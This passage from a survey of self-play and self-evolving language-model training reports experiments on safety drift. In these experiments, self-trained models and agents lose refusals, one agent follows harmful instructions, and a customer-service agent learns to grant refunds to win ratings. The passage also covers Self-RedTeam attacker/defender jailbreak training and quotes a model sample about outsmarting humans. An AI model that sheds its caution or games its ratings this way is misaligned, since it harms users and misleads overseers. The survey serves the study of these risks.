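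Human examples can also widen the range of questions a model sets at the start. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had models write 1,000 requests under each of several conditions. Without examples, the Vendi score was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4, 11.1 for GPT-5.5, and lower for the other two models. Drawing on a set of 175 seed instructions raised the score to 29.1, above the set's own 20.0. They didn't train the models between batches, so the experiment doesn't show whether the added breadth would last.

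### Refusals

A reward for correct code doesn't depend on whether the model would also write malware on request. If training on code makes the model more willing to write it, nothing in the loop corrects the change.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for such changes, which they call *misevolution*. They compared released Absolute Zero models with the original models from which they were trained, using several safety tests, including HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Every model gave fewer safe responses after self-training. The researchers also ran Absolute Zero on two 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps, testing them every 10 steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually, even though the training tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful.

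An extra phase of safety training only partly repaired the damage in one model, raising its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. These figures probably come from HarmBench, in which case the improvement is 13 requests out of 400.

The Absolute Zero models in this study began as base and coding models without the usual safety training for chat assistants. Such a model's response to a harmful request may count as safe only because it rambles. If self-training makes the model better at following instructions, it will also give more usable answers to harmful requests. Some of the decline in safety may therefore reflect greater competence rather than a loss of caution.

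That explanation fits SEAgent less well. SEAgent is a computer-using agent that practises on tasks chosen to suit its recent failures. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Shao and colleagues found that after self-training it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the sites.

It also works less well for the three models in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), which developers had already trained to follow instructions. These models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests. The researchers trained them with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, which combines a majority vote with a reward for novel reasoning. Refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and settled at around 70–75% by step 500. According to the paper, longer training would probably reduce refusals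 further, but the levelling-off gives some reason to doubt this.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* describes the decline in refusals as an inherent risk of unconstrained self-evolution. Testing that claim requires training the same models for just as long on mathematics and coding problems written by people. If refusals fell as far, the cause would be narrow training in general, and who wrote the tasks would matter little. Shao and colleagues themselves suggest that safety training may be superficial and easy to erode, which would apply to both kinds of training.

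These experiments measure refusals and unsafe actions. A model could keep refusing harmful requests while becoming less honest about its own work or starting to describe its goals differently. Tests of refusal would not detect either change.

### The alarming sample from Absolute Zero

Public concern about the output of such models has centred on one passage. During an Absolute Zero run, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Absolute Zero's developers flagged this as an "uh-oh moment", and Yu and colleagues cite it as a possible sign of unsafe reasoning.

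The model was planning a deliberately confusing Python puzzle at the time, because a setter's task is to write puzzles that are hard to solve. Its wording is strange, but this context makes it less sinister. One sample also can't show a trend. The untrained Llama model might write similar sentences just as often, and a long run produces so much text that someone looking for an alarming passage will probably find one. The sample is a good reason to look for evidence of drift, which would require giving the same prompts to the model before and after training, counting such statements in both sets of responses, and checking whether the model's actions had changed too.

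### Self-play with a safety reward

Self-play can also make a model safer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make it more deceptive, and the defender responds. An outside judge, WildGuard, checks whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the defender refused.

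The defender earns one reward for a harmless response and another for refusing only when the request is harmful. If each is worth 1 point, the defender earns 2 points for refusing a harmful request or for answering a harmless one harmlessly. It earns 0 for refusing a harmless request and loses 2 points for giving harmful help with a harmful one. The attacker gets the opposite score, plus a reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything.

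In one test, training cut the success rate of disguised attacks on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 from 23.7% to 9.4%. The share of harmless questions that the model answered rose from 92.4% to 94.9% on one test but fell from 98.4% to 93.6% on another. The improvement doesn't seem to come only from exploiting WildGuard, since attacks also succeeded less often when other judges scored them. But one method that attacks over several turns still succeeded 80% of the time against a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, compared with 88% before training.

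Liu and colleagues also prove that if both players reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, every response is safe. If any request led to a response with a negative score, the attacker would use that request, and the defender could do better by refusing, which scores zero. The proof defines "safe" by the judge's score, so it doesn't cover harm that the judge misses. Real training may also never reach the equilibrium.

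The difference in rewards explains much of the contrast with Absolute Zero. With a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, training the defender against a fixed set of attacks reduced the attack success rate on the same test from 16.9% to 12.2%, while self-play reduced it to 8.0%. Safety training against fixed attacks therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement. Absolute Zero doesn't reward the model for refusing harmful requests or answering harmless ones. Developers could add such a reward to a loop that trains on code, but they would need an outside judge and a supply of test requests.

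A safety reward also doesn't measure how well a model follows general instructions. The same Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9% to 21.0% when Self-RedTeam trained it on the safety game alone. Adding 30,000 examples of the original model's responses brought the win rate to 38.1%, much as keeping the original numbers preserves the bell curve's variance. The safety reward may not be wholly responsible for the drop, because a version with neither hidden reasoning nor the extra examples scored 37.7%.

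### How to detect drift

Drift in one respect can leave other measurements unchanged, so developers need several kinds of test. Published experiments cover these unevenly:

| What to track | What a decline would mean | Who has measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of topics and skills | The setter is repeating itself | Li and colleagues; Dineen and colleagues |
| Correctness of training answers, according to an outside model | The agent is learning more mistakes | Huang and colleagues, for R-Zero; Dineen and colleagues |
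| The judge's agreement with human rankings or answer keys | The judge's standards are moving | Yuan and colleagues, for Self-Rewarding models; Sun and colleagues, for Agentic Self-Learning |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | The model is losing its caution | Shao and colleagues; *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*; Liu and colleagues |

None of these experiments reports all four measures round by round. The safety figures for Absolute Zero come from other researchers, while its developers' benchmarks covered coding and mathematics. Developers should also measure how often the model answers harmless requests, as Liu and colleagues did.

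If a model is tested on 400 harmful requests and refuses about 95% of them, chance can account for a difference of one or two percentage points between rounds. A loss of one point per round would therefore look like noise, but it would add up to 20 points over 20 rounds. Developers should compare each round with the starting model as well as with the previous round.

Changes can also be sudden. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a simulated customer-service agent built up a memory of past cases while its weights stayed fixed. It behaved safely until about round 60, when it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The researchers tested the agent every ten rounds, but tests only at the start and at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

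## How far the loop can go

Developers can use frequent tests to decide when to stop a loop, but not to find out whether a better loop could have gone further. One old argument is that the limit is set before training starts, because a model that trains only on its own output can't learn anything new about the world.

### Facts and proofs

Suppose a model's training text ends in June, and a town elects one of four candidates as mayor in July. The model can write thousands of questions about the election, answer each one eight times and grade the answers, but the final model depends only on the starting weights, the training program and some random numbers, none of which the vote affected. The model may still guess the winner correctly, because older text may show which candidate was popular, but more rounds of training can't add to the evidence its weights held at the start.

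The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, states this generally:

I(W; Mₙ) ≤ I(W; M₀)

W is a fact about the world, M₀ is the starting model and Mₙ is the model after *n* rounds without outside input. The mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from this objection and give the usual reply that a model may contain knowledge it can't easily use. Self-training would then make this knowledge easier to use without adding any, and its limits would depend largely on computation.

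The number 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The number determines its factors, so anyone who knows arithmetic has all the information needed to find them, but doing so takes a long search. A loop that proposes factors, multiplies them and trains on its successes could get better at such searches without learning any new facts about the world. AlphaZero did something similar on a much larger scale, since the rules of chess determine which moves win but finding those moves takes search.

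Reasoning can settle some factual questions, as it can the proof. A model that knows when a bridge opened and when its engineer died can work out whether the engineer lived to see it open, even if no text contains the answer. But the model can't work out who won the July election from June's text. If an outside checker graded its guesses, the model would find the winner within a few tries, but the checker would have supplied the fact.

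A loop can also use problems that are easier to write than to solve. For example, a setter can multiply two large primes, keep them as the answer and ask the agent for the factors. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use this asymmetry in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* to explain how a weak setter and judge can train a stronger agent. They warn that the agent learns nothing from a problem that is too hard, because the answer looks random to it.

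### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues use the term *sharpening* for one way of bringing out a model's hidden knowledge. The model assigns a self-reward to each possible response, and training shifts probability towards the response with the highest self-reward. The self-reward could be a judge's grade or the response's share of the vote. Their theory uses the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives the response. With this reward, a model is fully sharpened when it almost always gives the response that the starting model was most likely to give.

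One way to get there is to sample many responses to each prompt, keep the most likely one and fine-tune the model on it. Another is reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The exact solution is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

With β at 0.25, this raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling. If the two answers to the divisibility problem from the first section were complete responses, the probability of 53 would rise from 62.5% to 92.8%.

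Sharpening raises the probabilities of the model's answers to a power, which never changes their order, so each question's end point is the answer the starting model already rated most likely. More rounds would only bring the model closer to that answer, unless practice on one question changes its preferences on another. AlphaZero started with random play and had no preference for good moves over bad ones, so sharpening alone could not have produced it, and the ranking of moves had to come from the rules of the game.

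The theory also requires *coverage*, meaning that the starting model must give its most likely response often enough for the program to find it by sampling. Huang and colleagues measure this as

coverage coefficient = average over prompts of 1 ÷ (probability of the most likely response)

If that probability is 0.5 for nine prompts and 0.001 for a tenth, the coefficient is (9 × 2 + 1,000) ÷ 10, or about 102, so a single badly covered prompt can dominate it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the coefficient, and that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement for some simplified classes of model.

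Even with good coverage, sharpening helps only if likely responses tend to be right. Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 responses to each question and choosing the most likely. For every combination of model and task, this did better than sampling one response at random. It beat *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token, less consistently. Choosing from more samples sometimes made results worse, because the most likely responses were often short and skipped the reasoning.

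Fine-tuning on the chosen responses also improved accuracy. For Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, the relative gains over greedy decoding by the original model were 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 2% on easier school problems. Huang and colleagues picked combinations that had done well in the sampling experiment and reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

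They also found that 50 samples nearly always included at least one correct answer. For four of their six main tasks, this is weak evidence that the models had a lot of unused knowledge, because the questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, and 50 random guesses among four options will almost certainly include the right one. The result is more informative for the two mathematics tasks, where chance is much less likely to produce the right number.

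### Does training add solutions?

*Pass@k* is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. It can show whether training has added solutions or only made existing ones more likely. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average pass@1 is 25.5%, but its pass@256 is about 96%, because 256 attempts usually include a success even on the harder problem. If training changes the solve rates to 95% and 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 47.5% but pass@256 falls to 51%. The model is now more reliable on the easier problem but will probably fail the harder one even with 256 attempts.

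Song and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they trained models on their own grades, with success rising for a few attempts and falling for many. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, found a different one when they ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. They tested it on 500 problems that they had kept out of training:

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
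|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.58% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.30% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 42.99% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.28% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.93% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Both measures rose slightly at first and then fell, though the rise in pass@8 between the second and fourth rounds was only eight problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model concentrating on answers it already favoured. That fits the shrinking variety of correct solutions, but it is probably not the whole explanation. A model that had fully concentrated on its favoured answers would solve each problem always or never, so its pass@1 and pass@8 would be equal. In the last round, pass@8 was still nearly twice pass@1. R-Zero's majority-vote labels become less accurate over time, so the model was probably also learning wrong answers.

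The scoring may exaggerate the decline. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly. In their main comparison, the untrained model scored 67.96% on MATH, far above the highest pass@1 score in this table. Some of the later failures could therefore be correct answers in an unexpected format.

Self-Guided Self-Play gives the best evidence that the loop can extend what a model can prove, because Lean checks the whole proof and a lucky guess at the answer isn't enough. But the theorems it proved after reinforcement learning alone had failed may already have been within the model's reach. The reinforcement learning run included about 1,200 attempts at each theorem, and a model with a constant 1-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt would have an 89% chance of failing all 1,200.

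The distinction is partly a matter of degree, since a language model gives almost every possible text some probability. A proof that appears once in a billion attempts is useless in practice, so training that makes it appear once in ten is valuable. Sharpening by the model's own ratings can make a response more likely only if the model already rates it highly. An outside checker can also reward a response that the model rates poorly, as long as the model produces it at least once.

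### Learnable information

In a position paper presented at ICML in 2026, Liu and colleagues argue that self-play keeps working only if each round's data contain more *learnable information* than the last, meaning patterns that a particular model can pick up and reuse. A page of sevens has almost nothing to learn, and a page of coin tosses is unpredictable but has no pattern. Output from a good random-number program has a pattern in principle, since a short program produced it, but a model with limited computing power can't find it.

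To make this precise, they look for the model P, within fixed limits on size and computation, that minimizes

description length = length of P + average cost of the data under P

The number of bits needed to encode the data with P is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that P gives the data. The length of the best P measures the learnable part of the data, called *epiplexity*, and the bits needed to encode the data with that P measure what is noise to that learner. In practice, epiplexity is estimated by adding up how many fewer bits each token takes after training than when the model first sees it. If 1,000 tokens take 3 bits each at first and 1 bit each after training, the estimate is 2,000 bits.

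One proposal would change current loops in three ways. The setter and judge would improve whenever the agent does, so that tasks and grades keep up with it. The model's size or thinking time would grow as the tasks become richer. The loop would also look for outside material suited to the agent's current weaknesses, for example by searching for documents on topics it keeps getting wrong.

Liu and colleagues used tasks like those in Absolute Zero in their experiments. Induction tasks, in which the agent has to write the hidden program, contained much more learnable information than the other two kinds. During self-play, the estimates of learnable information fluctuated widely instead of rising steadily, and Liu and colleagues report that the agent got worse and the setter's problems became repetitive. These results fit their argument but don't establish it. A direct test would compare two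 loops that differ mainly in learnable information and see whether only one stalled.

More learnable information isn't necessarily useful. If a setter wrote its questions in an invented code, the agent would have more to learn, but learning the code wouldn't make it better at mathematics. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some learnable structure may not help with the task and that epiplexity still needs wider testing.

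Wang and colleagues turn a related idea into a warning signal. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts the next round's:

information gain = average cost of the new text − average cost of the old text

If the small model has learned the old text perfectly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. These two terms can cancel. For example, one round's topics might be half algebra and half geometry, and the next round's all algebra. Each topic takes 1 bit to encode under the old distribution, so the gain is zero even though the setter has dropped geometry. Gibberish would produce a large gain.

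Despite these weaknesses, the signal was useful in their tests. For six self-training methods, it fell below 10% of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level gave an average accuracy of 46.32%, compared with 39.01% for training to the end. Using test scores to choose the best checkpoint would have added only another 0.83 points.

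### Which tasks enter training

*Survive or Collapse*, the study mentioned in the section on the task setter, separates two ways of keeping a loop tied to correct answers. One is a filter on the tasks, and the other is the reward for solving them. In the study, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights writes short Python programs and predicts their output. The filter runs each program twice, as Absolute Zero does, and rejects any that fail or give different outputs.

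The agent's reward is either 1 for matching Python's output or the share of its 16 answers that agree with one another. The setter earns more when the agent fails. It can measure failure against Python's output or against the answer it claimed itself. The researchers tried seven combinations:

| Filter | Setter's reward uses | Agent's reward uses | Python accuracy | Accuracy in the simpler language |
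|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct output | Correct output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Correct output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Setter's own answer | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Correct output | Correct output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Setter's own answer | Correct output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Correct output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Setter's own answer | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the simpler language, which has 15 operations and always returns one whole number. With the filter on, the agent gained almost as much from agreement alone as from correct outputs. This may be sharpening, but because accuracy in Python started at about 14%, some of the gain could come from learning the expected answer format.

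Without the filter, the pool fills with programs whose output varies from run to run, and the agent learns little even when it is rewarded for correct outputs. Such programs are impossible in the simpler language, where training with correct outputs left accuracy close to its starting level and training on agreement still did harm. In Python, agents trained on agreement collapsed sooner when the setter's reward used correct outputs, perhaps because the setter's cleaner programs made agreement easier to reach.

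In their survey, Chen and colleagues summarize these results by saying that collapse is the default when either the filter or the link between rewards and reality fails. That claim is too strong, since the filtered runs stayed stable when neither reward used a correct output. But those runs weren't closed loops, because Python still determined which programs were admitted.

The researchers also let a fraction of the rejected programs through, in the version where neither reward used correct outputs. When they let 5% through, the gap between the agent's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test programs hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but fell to 0.4% when 40% did. An average that included other kinds of task still looked normal at 40%, so it would have hidden the collapse.

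Another result casts some doubt on the exact thresholds. When the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through, accuracy at step 450 was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for a run that stayed strict. Letting 5% through from the start had lowered accuracy by less than one point. Runs may differ a lot by chance, or a model that has trained on clean tasks may be more sensitive to bad ones.

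Even when training was stable, the agent eventually stopped improving. With the strict filter and correct outputs in both rewards, it learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly until about step 440 and then stagnated. In a strictly filtered run without correct outputs in the rewards, fewer than 1% of new proposals were entering the training pool by the end. Relaxing the filter didn't help, because there were too few tasks at the right difficulty. The researchers suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

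### How long systems have kept improving

Most published loops are much shorter than the word "self-evolving" suggests:

| System | Weights | How long it improved | What graded the attempts | Main outside input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | 70 billion | Both self-graded updates | The model | Human-written examples, a fixed prompt writer |
| Dr. Zero | 7 billion | 2 rounds, then worse | Match with the setter's answer | Wikipedia |
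| R-Zero | 4 billion | 3 rounds, then worse | Majority vote | Fixed checks on format and repetition |
| R-Diverse | 4 and 8 billion | 5 rounds | Majority vote | A coding model and an encoder |
| Agentic Self-Learning | 7 billion | Several rounds, then level | The model | Wikipedia |
| J-Zero | 4 billion | 10 rounds | A judge in training | A ready-made scoring model |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | 3 billion | More than 250 steps | The model | Starter questions and rubrics |
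| *Survive or Collapse*, strict filter | 4 billion | About 440 steps, then level | Python | Python |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | 7 billion | About 200 rounds or more | Lean | Lean and 3,323 target theorems |

These lengths are hard to compare. R-Zero's three rounds contain 60 updates, fewer than a quarter of the steps in Multi-Agent Evolve's run. Its labelling stage uses 240,000 answers over those rounds, while Self-Guided Self-Play produces 6.3 million outputs in about 200 rounds. Some runs also ended before anyone could see a decline, and J-Zero's developers used benchmark scores to choose when to stop.

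The two longest runs with exact checks kept going for hundreds of rounds or steps, which fits the view that reliable grading extends a loop. Multi-Agent Evolve, which graded itself, is an exception, and the systems also differ in their tasks, tests and computing budgets. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running six methods on the same 4-billion-weight model for 15 rounds. All six improved, levelled off and then declined. However, Wang and colleagues ran the methods themselves, and each method's developers might have found settings that worked for longer.

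Correct grading doesn't guarantee continued improvement. *Better, Faster* (2026) extended STaR, which checks its training answers against a key, to five rounds on medical questions. The 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy rose and then fell, and the researchers suspect that it overfitted to easy examples. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a 4-billion-weight Gemma model trained on automatically graded coding tasks. Its success rate rose from 0% to 32.8% after about 15 steps, then fell back to 0% by step 20. This was a single run with a simple policy-gradient method, but it shows that unstable training can undo a gain despite automatic grading.

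### What outside input adds

*SPICE* uses documents as its outside input. The setter writes a question about a passage, and the agent has to answer without seeing the passage. If the passage is a news report about the July election, the loop now contains the winner's name, but the agent still has to produce that name before a reward can reinforce it. If the agent is choosing among four candidates, a random guess will be right a quarter of the time. If it must instead give the winner's exact vote count, it may never guess right, and GRPO will then have nothing to reinforce.

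Documents can supply missing facts, but the form of the question determines how easily the agent learns them. Documents can also keep the setter's reference answers accurate and give it more topics to write about. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that *SPICE* still depends on text that people wrote.

Liu and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about how far a fixed collection of documents can take training. They cite *SPICE* as evidence that a setter can keep finding harder questions in the same documents, but also say that training on a fixed collection amounts to fine-tuning on it and will eventually stall. Both could be true at different stages. A setter can use a report on an election to write questions about the winner, the margin and the effect of a third candidate, but it will eventually run out of new questions.

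*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes the self-play methods as versions of one objective, with one reward for the setter and another for the agent. A few human-written problems could guide either part, by showing the setter what a good question looks like or by providing answers that correct the agent's reward. Agentic Self-Learning used its small amount of real data for the judge instead, and test accuracy rose after progress had levelled off.

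When Wang and colleagues added outside samples after their warning signal had stopped the loop, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose 2.12 points, from 53.55 to 55.67. Their stopping rule alone had added a similar amount, 2.31 points, to a loop with neither the rule nor their method of weighting samples. Part of the gain from the outside data may come simply from more training.

Wang and colleagues chose outside samples by fitting one small model to the agent's correct answers and another to its wrong ones, then picking samples that resembled the wrong answers more than the correct ones. At every budget they tried, this worked better than choosing at random or by difficulty alone. From 1,500 samples upwards, also requiring the samples to differ from what the loop had already produced worked better still.

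Nobody knows how little outside input a training loop needs. Chen and colleagues' survey describes an experiment in which commercial models criticized and revised their own text for ten rounds. The amount of change fell by 55% over the run, but a single outside check in the third round increased it again. Because the experiment only tested text revision, it doesn't show that one check could sustain a training loop. The survey also reports a theoretical argument that systems degenerate if the share of outside information falls towards zero, but the argument doesn't give a minimum share for a run of ten or 100 rounds.

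### Automated AI research

These limits apply to a model training inside a program that people wrote. They don't carry over directly to automated AI research, where a system could rewrite the training program, collect new data, design a better judge or abandon self-play. Its experiments would also bring in information that its weights don't contain, such as whether a new training method works. Chen and colleagues' survey cites Google's AlphaEvolve, which found faster matrix-multiplication code and better data-centre schedules that Google then used in its own AI infrastructure. It also cites Anthropic's report that its Claude models were writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing what to research remained a bottleneck. That percentage measures how much work Claude does, not how much faster research is going. Judging research ideas is also still hard to automate.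 In a test on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, twelve leading models tended to be too optimistic about whether the proposals were sound. An automated researcher with that bias could waste many experiments on bad ideas, though it would still get outside information from the results.
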